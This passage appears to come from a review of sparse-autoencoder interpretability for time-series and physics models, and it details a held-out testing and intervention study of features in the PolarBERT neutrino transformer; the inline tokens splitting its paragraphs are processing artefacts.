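The cited successes begin with questions that nobody has answered yet. In one case, researchers looked for concepts that predict how many people click on a headline. In another, they looked for what a language model represents while it adds two numbers or plans the next line of a poem. An SAE can help with such questions because it provides a list of candidates, whereas a classifier needs someone to specify what to look for first.

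Most of the problems above are tolerable for this purpose. A pattern that one training run finds and another misses may still be real, and further runs will suggest more candidates. A feature that merges growing load with a daily cycle could still lead a researcher to test each part separately. But an unstable dictionary can't support the claim that a forecaster lacks a particular feature, such as one for public holidays.

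The defence fits some time-series studies better than others. A researcher who labels features by their correlation with a list of known concepts, such as trend, seasonality and level shifts, can't discover a concept that isn't on the list. In Mishra's study of Chronos, the interesting candidates might be active features without a label, if there are any. In the intensive-care and ECG studies, a language model described features from examples, so its descriptions could include patterns that nobody had thought of.

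Researchers also need to test a candidate pattern on new data, because some of a dictionary's thousands of features will match an outcome by chance. If they find that a pattern predicts clicks, they have learned something about headlines, but not necessarily about the model whose activations suggested the pattern. To learn about a forecasting model, they still have to change the pattern and see whether the forecast changes.

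### A stricter test with neutrinos

A particle-physics study gives an example of more careful testing. IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, records faint pulses of light, including each pulse's arrival time, its charge and the sensor that detected it. PolarBERT, a transformer pretrained on such pulses, summarizes up to 127 of them in a vector of 256 numbers. A small output network, called a head, uses this vector to estimate the direction the neutrino came from.

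Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained an SAE on this vector with 1,024 features, about 16 of them active per event. They split a million events into five separate sets: 75% to train the SAE, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find features that seemed to match a physical property, 6% to test those matches and 2% for interventions. A feature that matched a property by luck would probably fail the test on new events. Liu and Xie chose their PatchTST examples for their high correlations and did not retest them on separate data.

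The SAE's copies were accurate enough to rule out poor reconstruction, a common problem. Replacing the vector with the SAE's copy changed the estimated direction by 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees when the average vector was used instead. The researchers also compared candidates with matched controls and checked whether the results held in SAEs trained from other random seeds.

Features for an event's brightness, signal quality and geometry passed these tests, but the direction head barely used them. Removing or overwriting them, one at a time or in whole families, left the estimated direction almost unchanged. The vector is the head's only input, so this result can't be due to backup copies elsewhere in the network, which can hide a feature's role in models with redundant layers. The direction estimate depended mostly on one axis that was stable but had no simple physical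 name.

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a new head on the same frozen vector to predict the error in the direction estimate. This head did depend on the features for bright, clean events. When they kept only the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected events by the best single detector measurement.

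They describe the second head as a positive control, since anyone would expect brightness and signal quality to matter for uncertainty. It shows that a network can use these features, but not that the original direction estimate used them. It also shows that a claim that a model uses a feature should specify for which output. In a forecaster, a feature for faulty sensor readings might have no effect on the central forecast but a large effect on the forecast's range. A researcher who deleted the feature and measured only the error of the central forecast would wrongly conclude that the model ignores it.
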